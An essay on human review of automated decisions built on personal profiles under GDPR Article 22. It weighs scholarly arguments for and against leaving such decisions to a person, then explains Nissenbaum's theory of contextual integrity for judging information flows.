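# Human control over automated decisions based on personal profiles, and the norms that govern the information they use

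## Profiles, automated decisions and the role of the human reviewer

Banks, employers, online platforms and welfare agencies routinely use profiles to judge people. A profile is a set of recorded or inferred traits that an organisation uses to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan or whether their benefit claim should be checked for fraud. A decision is solely automated if software makes it from the profile and no human has a meaningful part in it. European lawmakers have restricted such decisions since the 1970s, mainly by requiring a person to take part beforehand or review the case afterwards. This person, the reviewer, checks, confirms or changes the system's output about an individual.

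Much of the research and litigation on the subject concerns whether the human reviewer makes any difference, which is still an open question. A separate question is whether the organisation should have received the information in the profile at all. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses this second question. It holds that privacy depends on information flowing according to the norms of the social setting it came from.

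The main legal text is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. The standard commentary on its rules about profiles is the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which lawyers usually cite as WP251. The European Data Protection Board has since replaced the Working Party, which was the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities.

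The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about an individual, such as work performance, economic situation, health or reliability. A shop that sorts its customers by age and gender only for an overview does not profile them, because it draws no conclusion about any individual customer. Automated decisions can also be made without a profile. The Working Party's example is a speeding fine based on a camera image alone. The fine depends on a profile only if the authority tracks the driver's habits over time and uses them to set the amount.

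### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies for an €8,000 loan on a lender's website. The lender first collects data, which in WP251's credit-scoring example includes the applicant's answers on the form, the history of her earlier accounts, including any arrears, and public records of fraud and insolvency. A person can already intervene at this stage. If the file contains an unpaid telephone bill that belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant can demand a correction, provided she knows about the entry, and a clerk who compares the file with her documents might notice the mistake unprompted.

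The lender's software then builds the profile. It checks the new file for traits that tended to accompany unpaid loans, which a model identified earlier from the records of past borrowers. The Working Party describes this as inferring something about an individual from "the qualities of others who appear statistically similar". Such an inference can be statistically sound and still wrong about the applicant. In WP251's medical example, a surgery's computer places a patient in the group most likely to get heart disease, and the profile is not necessarily inaccurate even if he never falls ill. Another of its examples is a hypothetical credit card company that lowers a customer's limit after analysing other people who live in the same area and shop at the same stores. The humans involved at this stage are mostly developers, who choose the data and test the model for error and bias, usually long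 before she applies.

The profile yields a score, such as 585, which the lender may calculate itself or obtain from a credit reference agency. In a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an agency's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

A score affects an applicant only once someone attaches a consequence to it. This lender refuses applicants who score below 600. A credit committee may have chosen that cutoff, which decides the outcome for everyone near it, but the committee chose it for all applicants and never considered this one. Between the score and the refusal, a loan officer could open the file, see that the telephone bill is not hers and approve the loan anyway. If no officer does so, the website displays a refusal within seconds. She can still complain afterward, and an employee can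 review the case and reverse the decision.

WP251 illustrates the legal boundary with an online loan of this kind. In one version, a human decides whether to grant the loan based on a profile that software alone produced. In the other, an algorithm decides, and the applicant receives the answer without any prior and meaningful human assessment. Everything up to the score, including the wrong telephone bill, may be identical in the two versions, but only the second falls under the special rule on automated decisions.

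### Where the person stands

A human in the loop is a person who must act before the decision takes effect. Under review on request, the decision takes effect at once and a person reviews it only after the individual objects. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, discuss this contrast using examples from the European Commission's 2020 policy paper on AI. The Commission's example of a human in the loop was that only a human should be able to reject an application for social security benefits. Its example of review on request was that a system may reject a credit card application as long as a human can review the decision afterwards.

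The difference matters because review on request happens only if the person who lost out asks for it. Lazcoz and de Hert cite two objections to this by the computer scientist Reuben Binns. The first is that contesting a decision takes resources that some people have less of, so the safeguard tends to favour those who are already better off. The second is that errors in a person's favour go uncorrected, since nobody challenges a loan or benefit that the system granted by mistake.

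Other people only design the system or monitor it as it runs. The Commission's paper mentions a driverless car with a stop button, and one that must halt when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable. The lender's equivalent would be an analyst who follows default rates and can suspend the model. She may prevent much harm, but she never sees the woman's application, so she cannot notice the telephone bill. It would be odd to count her as taking part in the decision. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, considered the argument that no decision is wholly automated because people write the programs, and rejected it because it would leave the legal rule with no practical effect.

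Even a reviewer placed at the right point in the process may trust the system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject or discount the output even when it is reliable. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, counts both undue aversion and excessive trust among the ways reviewers fail, and adds that reviewers may bring biases of their own. A loan officer with automation bias would accept the 585 without question, while one with algorithm aversion might approve applicants whom the model had correctly marked as unable to repay.

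### Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions, with or without profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The rule applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and its effects are serious enough.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Bygrave, discussing the same word in an earlier directive, argued for a broad reading that would include what an organisation calls a plan or advice, as long as it binds its maker to some degree, so that the maker is likely to act on it. Bygrave also proposed a relative test for "solely", under which a decision is solely automated if nobody actively exercises real influence on the outcome, even if it is formally issued in an employee's name.

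Under the Working Party's guidance, a decision has legal effects if it cancels a contract, denies child or housing benefit or refuses entry to a country. Decisions about credit, health services, jobs and university places may have similarly significant effects. Most targeted advertising falls below this threshold, but regularly targeting a person in financial difficulty with high-interest loans might meet it. The refused applicant's case clearly meets it, since the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

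Even when all the conditions hold, Article 22(2) permits the decision on any of three grounds:

- it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable measures to protect the person;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The Working Party reads "necessary" narrowly, so an organisation cannot rely on the contract ground if a less intrusive method would also be effective. But it accepts that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may have to sift them automatically. This is a considerable concession, because large volumes are among the most common reasons for automating. A stricter rule covers sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, which these decisions may use only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest grounded in law, and in either case with suitable safeguards.

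An organisation that relies on contract or consent must also provide the safeguards in Article 22(3), which at a minimum allow the person to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. According to WP251, the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data thoroughly, including anything the person has added. For decisions that a statute authorises, the GDPR leaves the choice of suitable safeguards to that statute.

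Article 22 gives humans two different jobs, a distinction central to Lazcoz and de Hert's analysis. If the loan officer takes a meaningful part in the decision before the refusal goes out, the decision is not solely automated and Article 22(1) does not apply. If the officer looks at the file only after the applicant complains, the decision remains automated and is lawful only because one of the exceptions covers it. The officer's intervention is then a safeguard attached to that exception.

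When an officer is in the loop, the applicant gets human attention without having to ask, but she loses the Article 22(3) rights to demand it and to contest the result. She may also never learn that an officer was involved because, as Lazcoz and de Hert point out, people have no individual right to information about the humans in the loop or access to them. The lender escapes specific duties to disclose the automated decision and to explain its logic and likely consequences. Levitina sees a risk that organisations will exploit a narrow reading of the rule by adding a human and then telling people nothing about the automation. A lender can therefore benefit legally from an inexpensive officer who changes few decisions. This creates an incentive for nominal review, which exists on paper but has no real influence on outcomes.

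### From the French law of 1978 to the regulators' guidelines

The rule is older than most of the technology it now applies to. The final text of France's data protection law of January 1978, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile. Administrative and private decisions of that kind could use an automated profile, but not as their only basis. The next article gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results an organisation used against them.

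According to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022), a similar provision entered EU law at France's insistence as Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate aspects of a person such as work performance, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. Bygrave finds two main concerns in the Commission's explanations of its drafts. The first was that people would lose the capacity to influence important decisions if institutions judged them only by their "data shadow", the image formed by their records. The second was that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a computer's result, which "has an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. This description of automation bias, written in the early 1990s, is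 in tension with a rule whose remedy is to add a human decision-maker.

Article 15 obliged member states to grant a right but did not itself ban automated decisions. Bygrave noted that a country could therefore allow them unless the person concerned objected. Italy prohibited them for courts and public authorities, and granted a qualified right to object to private decisions. On Bygrave's reading, even a successful objection only required the organisation to review its criteria critically, not to change them. Lazcoz and de Hert recall that authorities rarely enforced the provision and that organisations easily got round it.

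The GDPR kept the directive's wording about a "right", so it remained unclear whether the rule was a prohibition or a right that people had to invoke. In WP251, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018, the Working Party interpreted Article 22(1) as a general prohibition that protects people even if they do not invoke it. Its argument rests partly on the preamble, which says that automated decisions "should be allowed" in the excepted cases, implying that they are otherwise not allowed. The Working Party also argued that a prohibition would automatically protect people from the effects of such processing.

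Thouvenin and colleagues disagree, though they acknowledge that most scholars side with the regulators. They read Article 22(1) as a right that each person may choose to exercise. If it is a prohibition, a lender that automates refusals outside the exceptions faces fines even if no applicant is harmed. If it is a right, the lender may automate refusals as long as it can decide by other means when an applicant invokes that right and no exception applies. In 2022 the three scholars knew of one Austrian and two Dutch courts that had read the article as a prohibition, none of which had explained why. The Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the point.

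Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the Commission has since tried to change that reading, and that wider amendments to the GDPR were heading into negotiations between the EU institutions in October 2026. The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026 with a more permissive rule.

The Working Party stated that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still "solely" automated. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. These criteria concern the reviewer's position more than the results of the review. WP251 sets no minimum time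 per case and no share of outputs that reviewers must change before their involvement counts.

### What the rule leaves out

A system that only supports a human decision falls outside Article 22, provided the human's part is meaningful. The Working Party gives the example of a bank that considers a borrower's credit score before granting a mortgage, where a person meaningfully intervenes before any decision applies. It adds that organisations that cannot rely on any of the exceptions may keep the profile and increase human intervention until the process is no longer fully automated. But since the SCHUFA ruling, a score that one company produces can itself be an automated decision if the company using it draws strongly on it. Rijo notes that this brings credit bureaus as well as lenders within Article 22.

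The applicant keeps some protection where Article 22 does not apply. The general rules of the GDPR cover every profile, so the lender still needs a lawful basis and must process her data fairly and keep it accurate. She can ask to see the data that went into the profile and have errors corrected in both the score and the underlying file. The Working Party considers that the lender must also assess the risks in advance if it bases decisions with such effects on systematic and extensive profiling, even when the process is not wholly automated. However, she cannot insist under Article 22 that a second person look at her case, or contest the outcome.

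The legal position then depends on what the loan officer did with the score of 585. If she read the file and weighed it, the law has achieved its purpose. If she confirmed the score in a few seconds, the refusal was solely automated and the applicant should have had all the Article 22 safeguards. An outsider cannot tell the two cases apart. Levitina considers non-compliance practically impossible to detect when people receive no information about the automation or how it works. The organisation that would have to supply that information is also the one claiming that a human decided.

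## The arguments for leaving the decision to a person

Article 22 rests on the belief that a decision is better, or more legitimate, when a person takes part. Scholars have made four main arguments for this belief: that only a person can do justice to the individual case, that a purely mechanical process offends human dignity, that people need someone who will hear their objections and answer for the result, and that those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves.

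The American law professor Aziz Huq makes the most detailed case against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers most of these grounds as they apply to public authorities and finds that none justifies such a right. Like Bygrave, Huq does not count the people who design a model as making the decision, so the right he examines is to human judgment after the software has classified the individual.

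*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide issued for consultation by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives an example in which software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. A reviewer might quickly notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day.

### Individual justice

*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) discusses individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. The argument starts from the premise that people are entitled to this in at least some decisions. A model cannot provide it because it scores each person by patterns in other people's records, while a human can weigh the particular features of one case. Those decisions therefore need human judgment, which Binns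 holds is the only thing that can meaningfully serve individual justice.

In an earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns traces this idea to Aristotle's remark that nobody can make correct general statements about some matters, including human behaviour. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, applies a similar idea to courts. The law has historically gained credibility through close examination of the individual, whereas a predictive algorithm's authority comes from whole populations, and Geddes considers the two incompatible.

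According to Binns's earlier paper, a human in the loop can look at information that the software does not consider and can reason differently about mitigating circumstances. The dentist's appointment is a case of missing information, as are the AP's other examples, such as a misplaced comma that makes an amount look like fraud, or an address field left empty because the person's address is protected. A developer who had foreseen these problems could have prevented them. For example, if the employer linked the clocking system to the leave calendar, the software would not flag the worker.

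*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) describes adding inputs to the model as the natural first step in fitting a rule to an individual, but notes that perfect individualisation is difficult. Developers can add inputs only for the exceptions they have thought of. Another drawback is that the model needs more personal data. An employer that wanted to excuse every medical absence automatically, for example, would have to collect data about its workers' health.

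Suppose instead that the worker was late because she had spent the night in hospital with her father. A fuller data set might record where she was, but someone would still have to decide how far that excused her lateness. This example supports Binns's argument much better than the dentist example, because the difficulty would remain even if the employer had all the facts.

One objection is that people generalise too. A reviewer who excuses the dentist's appointment applies a rule about medical absences, and an experienced loan officer judges an applicant by earlier borrowers. Huq cites the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer for the point that even good judgment often rests on sound generalisations. Developers can also give a system evidence about the individual, and officials can rely on statistics, so the division of labour that the argument assumes is not inevitable.

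I think the objection defeats the strict version of the argument, in which the human judges without generalising at all.

 

A weaker version of the argument still holds. A person can notice that a generalisation does not fit a case and set it aside, whereas a scoring model keeps applying it until someone changes the model. But people have this advantage only over scoring models, because a language model can now read a worker's written explanation and respond to facts that no developer foresaw.

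Huq accepts that the type of evidence matters for some decisions, and illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out of the room, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend believes it because she walks past and sees it. If the screen was not blue, the owner was unlucky, but the friend's mistake needs an explanation, because what she saw should have depended on the actual colour. Statistics about a group are like the owner's evidence because they stay the same whatever the individual did. Huq concludes that they are a poor basis for holding someone responsible for a past act, since penalties that do not depend on conduct cannot deter it. He sees no such objection to using them for predictions, such as those behind bail and parole.

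He adds that deterrence is the state's interest and gives the individual no ground for complaint. That seems too hasty, because a worker whose employer blames her for something she did not do has a grievance of her own, whether or not the blame deters anyone else.

Individual justice can also conflict with equal treatment. If one officer makes an exception for an applicant and a colleague refuses it to someone in the same position, the second applicant has reason to object. Binns considers it an unsolved challenge to reconcile individual justice with consistency and non-discrimination, and to address the risk that organisations will apply human judgment unevenly. Levesque (2024) calls this uneven application "analog privilege". In case studies of legal technology and content moderation, human attention goes to the well-off or to a select few, and everyone else gets an automated approximation.

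### Dignity

The argument from dignity begins with Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. On this view, an organisation that lets software sort people by score, without anyone considering them as persons, treats them as objects and wrongs them even if the score is accurate. Courts have applied the principle in other settings. Huq cites a 2006 decision in which the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision allowing the state to shoot down a hijacked aircraft, and condemned state action that turns people into objects and strips them of their rights.

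Ordinary people also make this complaint, as the title of *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) suggests. Participants in its three studies read about hypothetical automated decisions and used a five-point scale to rate statements about, for example, whether the process was fair and the outcome deserved. The researchers had to leave out a standard question about whether people could express their views and feelings, partly because it made little sense for an interaction with a computer. Such studies can show that people feel diminished, but not that anyone has wronged them.

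Huq's first objection is that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything. A 2011 survey of US Supreme Court opinions found five different uses of the word. His second objection is empirical. Human officials in welfare offices and criminal courts may rank people in a hurry, discuss their failings in front of others or simply dislike them, and an impersonal process spares people this treatment. Huq mentions that users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged, and suggests that an automated interface might also ease the stigma of claiming welfare. He also expects attitudes to change, so that the next generation may find mundane what people now find dehumanising.

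A defender of the argument can reply that Huq is discussing how people feel about their treatment, not how the organisation treats them. A claimant may be relieved to avoid the welfare office and still have a right to someone's consideration. But if this is right, nominal review fails the Kantian test as badly as full automation does, so whoever makes the decision must give it real attention. The argument must also be limited to decisions that evaluate a person, since it would be strange to call a speeding fine based on a camera image an affront to dignity.

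It is hard to say what that attention consists of. The AP lists suggestions from the literature, including empathy, conscience, creativity and moral ability, but concedes that this is perhaps the question with the least clear answer. The example of the dentist's appointment does little to answer it, because a correct calendar entry would have solved the worker's problem without anyone treating her differently as a person.

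### Contest and answerability

Lazcoz and de Hert understand dignity more practically, as exercising influence over a decision. They compare a person without this influence to Joseph K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who faces an authority that will not reason with him. They argue that people should be able to influence decisions that seriously affect them, and that they can do so only if someone in the organisation can listen and change the result, so the organisation must provide such a person. In this account, the reviewer matters only because she makes the right to contest effective.

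The warehouse example supports this argument. The worker knows about the dentist and the software does not, so a manager who hears her explanation can withdraw the flag. But the listener may not have to be human. An online form that accepted an appointment card and cancelled the flag would serve her just as well. Huq similarly argues that the best available explanation of a complex model's output may come from another program. He considers the remaining wish to talk to a person little more than an aesthetic preference.

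He also doubts that people have a general claim to reasons. Legislatures change people's rights without giving reasons, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear cases without explanation. In his view, automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the model's purpose and data. This answer is incomplete, because the designers' reasons justify a rule for everyone, and a person who believes the rule should not apply to her still needs somebody who can consider that claim.

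In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend an individual right to contest automated decisions, modelled on the American guarantee of due process. They want lawmakers to provide this right in addition to oversight of systems as a whole.

Lazcoz and de Hert are cautious about relying on individuals to bring challenges. They put more weight on the risk that the organisation loses control. Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires an organisation to comply with the data protection principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. An organisation cannot meet that duty if it defers to software it does not oversee, so it needs people who understand the system well enough to take charge of it. On this view, human involvement is meaningful if the organisation can show that its reviewers contribute to lawful, fair and accurate processing.

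In a discussion of no-fly lists that Lazcoz and de Hert quote, Scott Robbins and Adam Henschke make a stronger claim about responsibility. They argue that restricting someone's rights is a moral decision and that only a human being can accept the moral responsibility for it.

Even if that is right, it does not follow that a person must decide each case. An employer can take responsibility for its clocking software as it does for a forklift, by testing it, monitoring how it performs and compensating the people it harms. Lazcoz and de Hert would go further, but they agree that adding a reviewer is not enough. They want organisations to assess, before deployment and throughout the system's life, whether human involvement achieves anything.

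### Standing in the judged person's place

Many defences of human judgment depend on people catching errors that machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect such defences to weaken as the technology improves, and offer one that does not depend on outcomes. Their premise is that in a democracy, those who make decisions about others should be liable to undergo the same process and its effects. Because a machine cannot be a defendant, they argue, some judgments should stay with people even if machines come to get better results by every measure.

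They call this property role-reversibility, and their model case is the criminal jury. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be on trial herself, so her verdict is a form of self-rule as well as power over someone else. They add, half in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends by other means. For example, if the purpose is to keep officials from imposing burdens they never expect to bear, a machine with no interests of its own may not need that restraint. The reply succeeds only if role-reversibility has no value apart from such ends, and its defenders believe it does.

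Another difficulty is that human judges may not fully meet the standard themselves. A welfare official with a secure salary is formally subject to the rules on benefits but may never need to claim any. The premise is harder to apply outside public institutions, because a bank that refuses a loan does not claim to act on behalf of its applicants. The warehouse reviewer probably also clocks in and visits the dentist, which may help her understand the worker. That understanding may make her decision more accurate, but role-reversibility was supposed to matter regardless of accuracy.

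*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, a later paper by Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), connects the idea to mercy. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy is discretionary, so no one can have a right to it, and that it has become rare even in criminal justice. His objection weakens an individual's claim to a merciful decision, but it leaves open whether a legal system should keep a place where somebody can show mercy, which is mainly what they argue for. The example of the worker at the dentist doesn't support their argument, because she has done nothing that calls for mercy.

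### Counting errors across the whole system

Huq's own main argument is about mistakes, and he tests it on a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq finds the story troubling but thinks it is misleading, because it draws attention to one applicant whom a reviewer helped and away from the errors that reviewers introduce in other cases.

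To illustrate his point, suppose a system decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 40% of the mistakes, or 20 errors. If she also wrongly changes 4% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 38 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 68. To reduce the total, she could wrongly change no more than about 2% of the correct decisions. This limit gets lower as the system becomes more accurate.

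Huq believes that reviewers often fail it, and cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions worse. He also points to federal sentencing in the United States, where until 2005 judges had to follow guidelines that worked like a simple formula. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges grew, almost doubling in some districts, and some studies found wider racial disparities as well. It is harder to say whether this discretion made sentences less just, because there is no agreed correct sentence to compare them with.

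Huq also rejects a law that would offer human review only to people the software has turned down, or only to those who narrowly missed the cutoff. People the system correctly refused, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will also appeal. He expects wealth, education and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. A reviewer cannot reliably tell people who were correctly refused from those who were not, and her mistakes can harm others. A benefit granted to the wrong person may be unavailable to someone in need, and a defendant released by mistake may commit a violent crime.

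He adds that many legal rules leave a reviewer nothing to consider. If a statute makes eligibility depend on a fixed list of facts, an unusual circumstance outside the list is irrelevant. If the model lacks information that matters, the remedy is to improve the data for everyone. Correcting cases one at a time takes resources away from testing and may delay that improvement.

These points are weakest in Taylor's case, which prompted them. The authority had the facts wrong, and even a rigid rule gives the wrong answer when applied to the wrong facts, so Taylor was not seeking an exception to the rule. Repairing the database later would not have housed her in the meantime. Huq replies that a single mistake does not prove a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions by requiring proof only beyond reasonable doubt. But that standard also reflects a judgment that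 convicting the innocent is much worse than acquitting the guilty. If wrongly refusing housing is likewise worse than wrongly granting it, a review that increases the total number of errors could still be worth having.

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that meets common industry standards and does not rely on flawed training data. He offers this tentatively and leaves the details for later work. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates his proposal as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

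### Biased and inconsistent people

A more popular objection to human judgment is that people are bad at it. They are slow, prejudiced and swayed by irrelevant things, and two officials can treat identical cases differently. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2024) call this the "Awful Human Argument". They agree that people have these flaws but reject the conclusion that machines should take over.

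People who favour leaving the decision to a person argue mainly that software changes the decision, rather than making the same one with fewer flaws, because it gives more weight to whatever an organisation can measure. A university that wanted perfect consistency could admit students on grades and test scores alone, but most also want some unusual applicants and a balanced class, and these aims conflict. In criminal sentencing, a model can estimate the chance that a defendant will reoffend, but it cannot determine how much that chance should count, because the length of a just sentence depends on what punishment is for.

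Those who favour human decisions also see some value in inconsistency. A biased official affects a limited number of cases, while a biased system repeats the same bias in every case it handles. If ten lenders have different prejudices, an applicant rejected by one can try another, but if all ten use the same score, the others will reject her too. This argument does not help a person who meets the prejudiced official, and it fails if the officials share a prejudice, as they often have.

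Solove and Matsumi also have little confidence in reviewers, and they criticise what they call the "Better Together Argument", which holds that people and machines jointly decide better than people do alone. They argue that reviewers are prone to automation bias, that reviewers also depart from the software in the wrong cases, and that there is no workable plan yet for combining human and machine decision-making. Their essay therefore supports human control over what a decision is for and which factors count much more than it supports a rule that adds an employee at the end of the process.

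This brings Solove and Matsumi closer to Huq than the titles of their papers suggest. Huq concedes that machine decisions are inappropriate for questions with an ethical or other normative element, and he thinks these include much of what courts decide. The two sides disagree over how many decisions about people are only predictions. Huq classes bail and parole as predictive. Solove and Matsumi would reply that a forecast of reoffending is not enough to settle whom to release, because someone must still decide how much risk justifies keeping a person in prison.

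### Which arguments need a person, and when

Role-reversibility requires a human decision-maker in every case it covers, because a machine's verdict would break the principle before anyone could appeal. But it covers few cases. It is most convincing for criminal guilt and punishment, and it has little bearing on decisions about loans or warehouse shifts.

The arguments from individual justice and dignity also support having a person act before the decision takes effect. Someone with exceptional circumstances may not know that the software ignored them, so she may never ask for a review. And if dignity requires that someone consider a person before judging her, an apology afterwards is too late. Taken literally, both arguments would rule out automatic screening of job applications, however many arrived. It is more defensible to apply them only to decisions that evaluate a person's conduct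 or character, require a value judgment, or do harm that is difficult to undo.

Review on request satisfies the argument from contest if people learn of the decision, can object without much effort and get an answer before serious harm occurs. For the worker at the dentist, review on request would be enough if the flag only went into a manager's file. If the software were set to dock her pay or end her contract the same morning, a person would need to review the flag before it did so. Binns's two objections to review on request would still apply.

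Answerability and accuracy require named people with the power to test, correct and withdraw the system, and an organisation that bears the consequences when it fails. They don't require either form of review in each case. Adam-Prassl (2026) argues along similar lines in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed on every ground offered for it, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and he wants the law to foster human agency by means that go beyond a human in the loop. In the warehouse, that might mean letting workers help decide what counts as underperformance before the software measures it.

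## Contextual integrity: which flows of information fit their setting

The arguments for a human decision-maker don't settle what information that person may use. An employer could give a careful, well-trained reviewer a file that includes a worker's pharmacy purchases. Many people would object to her having this information, whatever she decided. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is an attempt to explain such objections and to separate the justified ones from mere discomfort with something new.

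### From two norms to five parameters

Older accounts of privacy mostly protected secrets or gave people control over intimate facts. They offered little protection against the recording of things anyone nearby could see, such as a person's movements in the street or purchases in a shop. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that systematic monitoring in public can still violate privacy. The article builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice", separate areas of social life with their own principles. On this view, health care, education, employment and the market also have their own rules about personal information, and a practice that breaks them can be unjust even if the information was never secret.

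The 2004 version of contextual integrity had two kinds of norm, and a breach of either violates contextual integrity. Norms of appropriateness determine which information people may reveal or ask for in a setting, while norms of distribution determine who may pass it on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) illustrates both. People discuss their physical condition with a doctor and their investments with a financial adviser, but not the reverse. Friends may tell each other almost anything, but a friend who repeats it to a third person breaches a norm of distribution.

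Nissenbaum later merged the two. The essay *Privacy in Context* (2007) explains that attempts to formalize the theory had shown that the type of information works like any other element of a norm, so it needed no category of its own. Nissenbaum's 2010 book of the same title defines informational norms as rules for how particular types of information about a person may pass between actors, each in a particular role, according to a transmission principle.

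A complete norm therefore has five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Confidentiality, legal compulsion, need, sale and consent are all transmission principles. Because consent is only one of several, the theory differs from approaches that make privacy depend on consent alone. For example, a witness under oath has to answer whether or not she agrees to, and people don't generally think the court has invaded her privacy merely by asking.

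### One norm, changed five times

A simple norm in health care is that a patient tells her doctor about her own symptoms and the doctor keeps them confidential. The patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, symptoms are the type of information, and confidentiality is the transmission principle. The table changes one parameter at a time.

| Parameter changed | New flow | Does it breach the norm? |
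|---|---|---|
| Subject | She tells the doctor about a neighbour's symptoms | Usually, although a parent's heart disease belongs in her family history |
| Sender | Her manager telephones the doctor to describe her symptoms | Usually, but not if she has collapsed at work |
| Recipient | She has the same confidential conversation with a bank clerk who asked about her health | Yes, because the clerk has no part in treating her |
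| Type of information | The doctor asks about her investments | Yes |
| Transmission principle | The doctor is free to sell what she says | Yes |

These verdicts are ordinary expectations about health care, and another society might have different ones. Nissenbaum accepts that norms vary between cultures and periods.

Real disputes often involve several parameters at once, so it helps to vary them separately. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, part of a textbook on social research, compares a doctor who shares a patient's records with another doctor to one who sells them to a marketing company. The recipient and the transmission principle both differ, so we can't tell from the patient's anger at the sale which of the two she objects to. She might be just as angry if her doctor had sold the records to a specialist.

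*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) reports two large survey experiments in which people's judgments reflected all five parameters. If a description left some of them out, different people could interpret it differently. Many privacy notices are incomplete in this way. A lender that says "we use your data to assess your application" names the subject and a recipient, but not what it collects, from whom or on what terms.

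The type of information alone also does little to explain how survey participants judge its use in decisions about people. Participants in *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) expected the use of traits such as creativity and motivation to lead to inconsistent and biased decisions in education, but not in hiring.

### How to judge a new practice

In the 2010 book's procedure, an analyst first describes the new practice as flows of information, identifies the setting and specifies the parameters, which are the actors, the type of information and the transmission principle. The analyst then compares the result with entrenched norms, the settled expectations in that setting. If a change in any parameter departs from those norms, the practice is a prima facie violation, and there is a presumption against it.

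The 2007 essay uses electronic road tolls as its example. A collector who took cash did not know who the drivers were and might remember a few cars for a while. A transponder sends the vehicle's identity to a central database that holds past trips and credit card details, and many others can consult it. Defenders of the system said that it posed no new threat because drivers are already in public, but the type of information, its recipients and the terms on which it is shared have all changed.

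A good enough reason can overcome the presumption. The 2019 article sets out three layers for judging whether a reason is good enough. The analyst considers the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness, autonomy and freedom of speech, and finally the purposes of the setting itself. Only the last layer is distinctive to the theory, since most debates about privacy already cover the first two.

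The purposes of a setting can justify both sharing information and keeping it secret. Doctors must inform public health officials about patients with certain diseases, which departs from strict confidentiality. Nissenbaum's book defends this rule by the aims of health care, which include preventing the spread of disease, rather than by weighing the patient's interests against everyone else's. The same aims usually favour confidentiality, because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. In the 2007 essay, the purposes of democracy similarly explain why citizens vote in secret and their representatives vote openly. Secrecy gives the mail clerk and the chief executive an equal voice, while representatives have to answer to the people who elected them.

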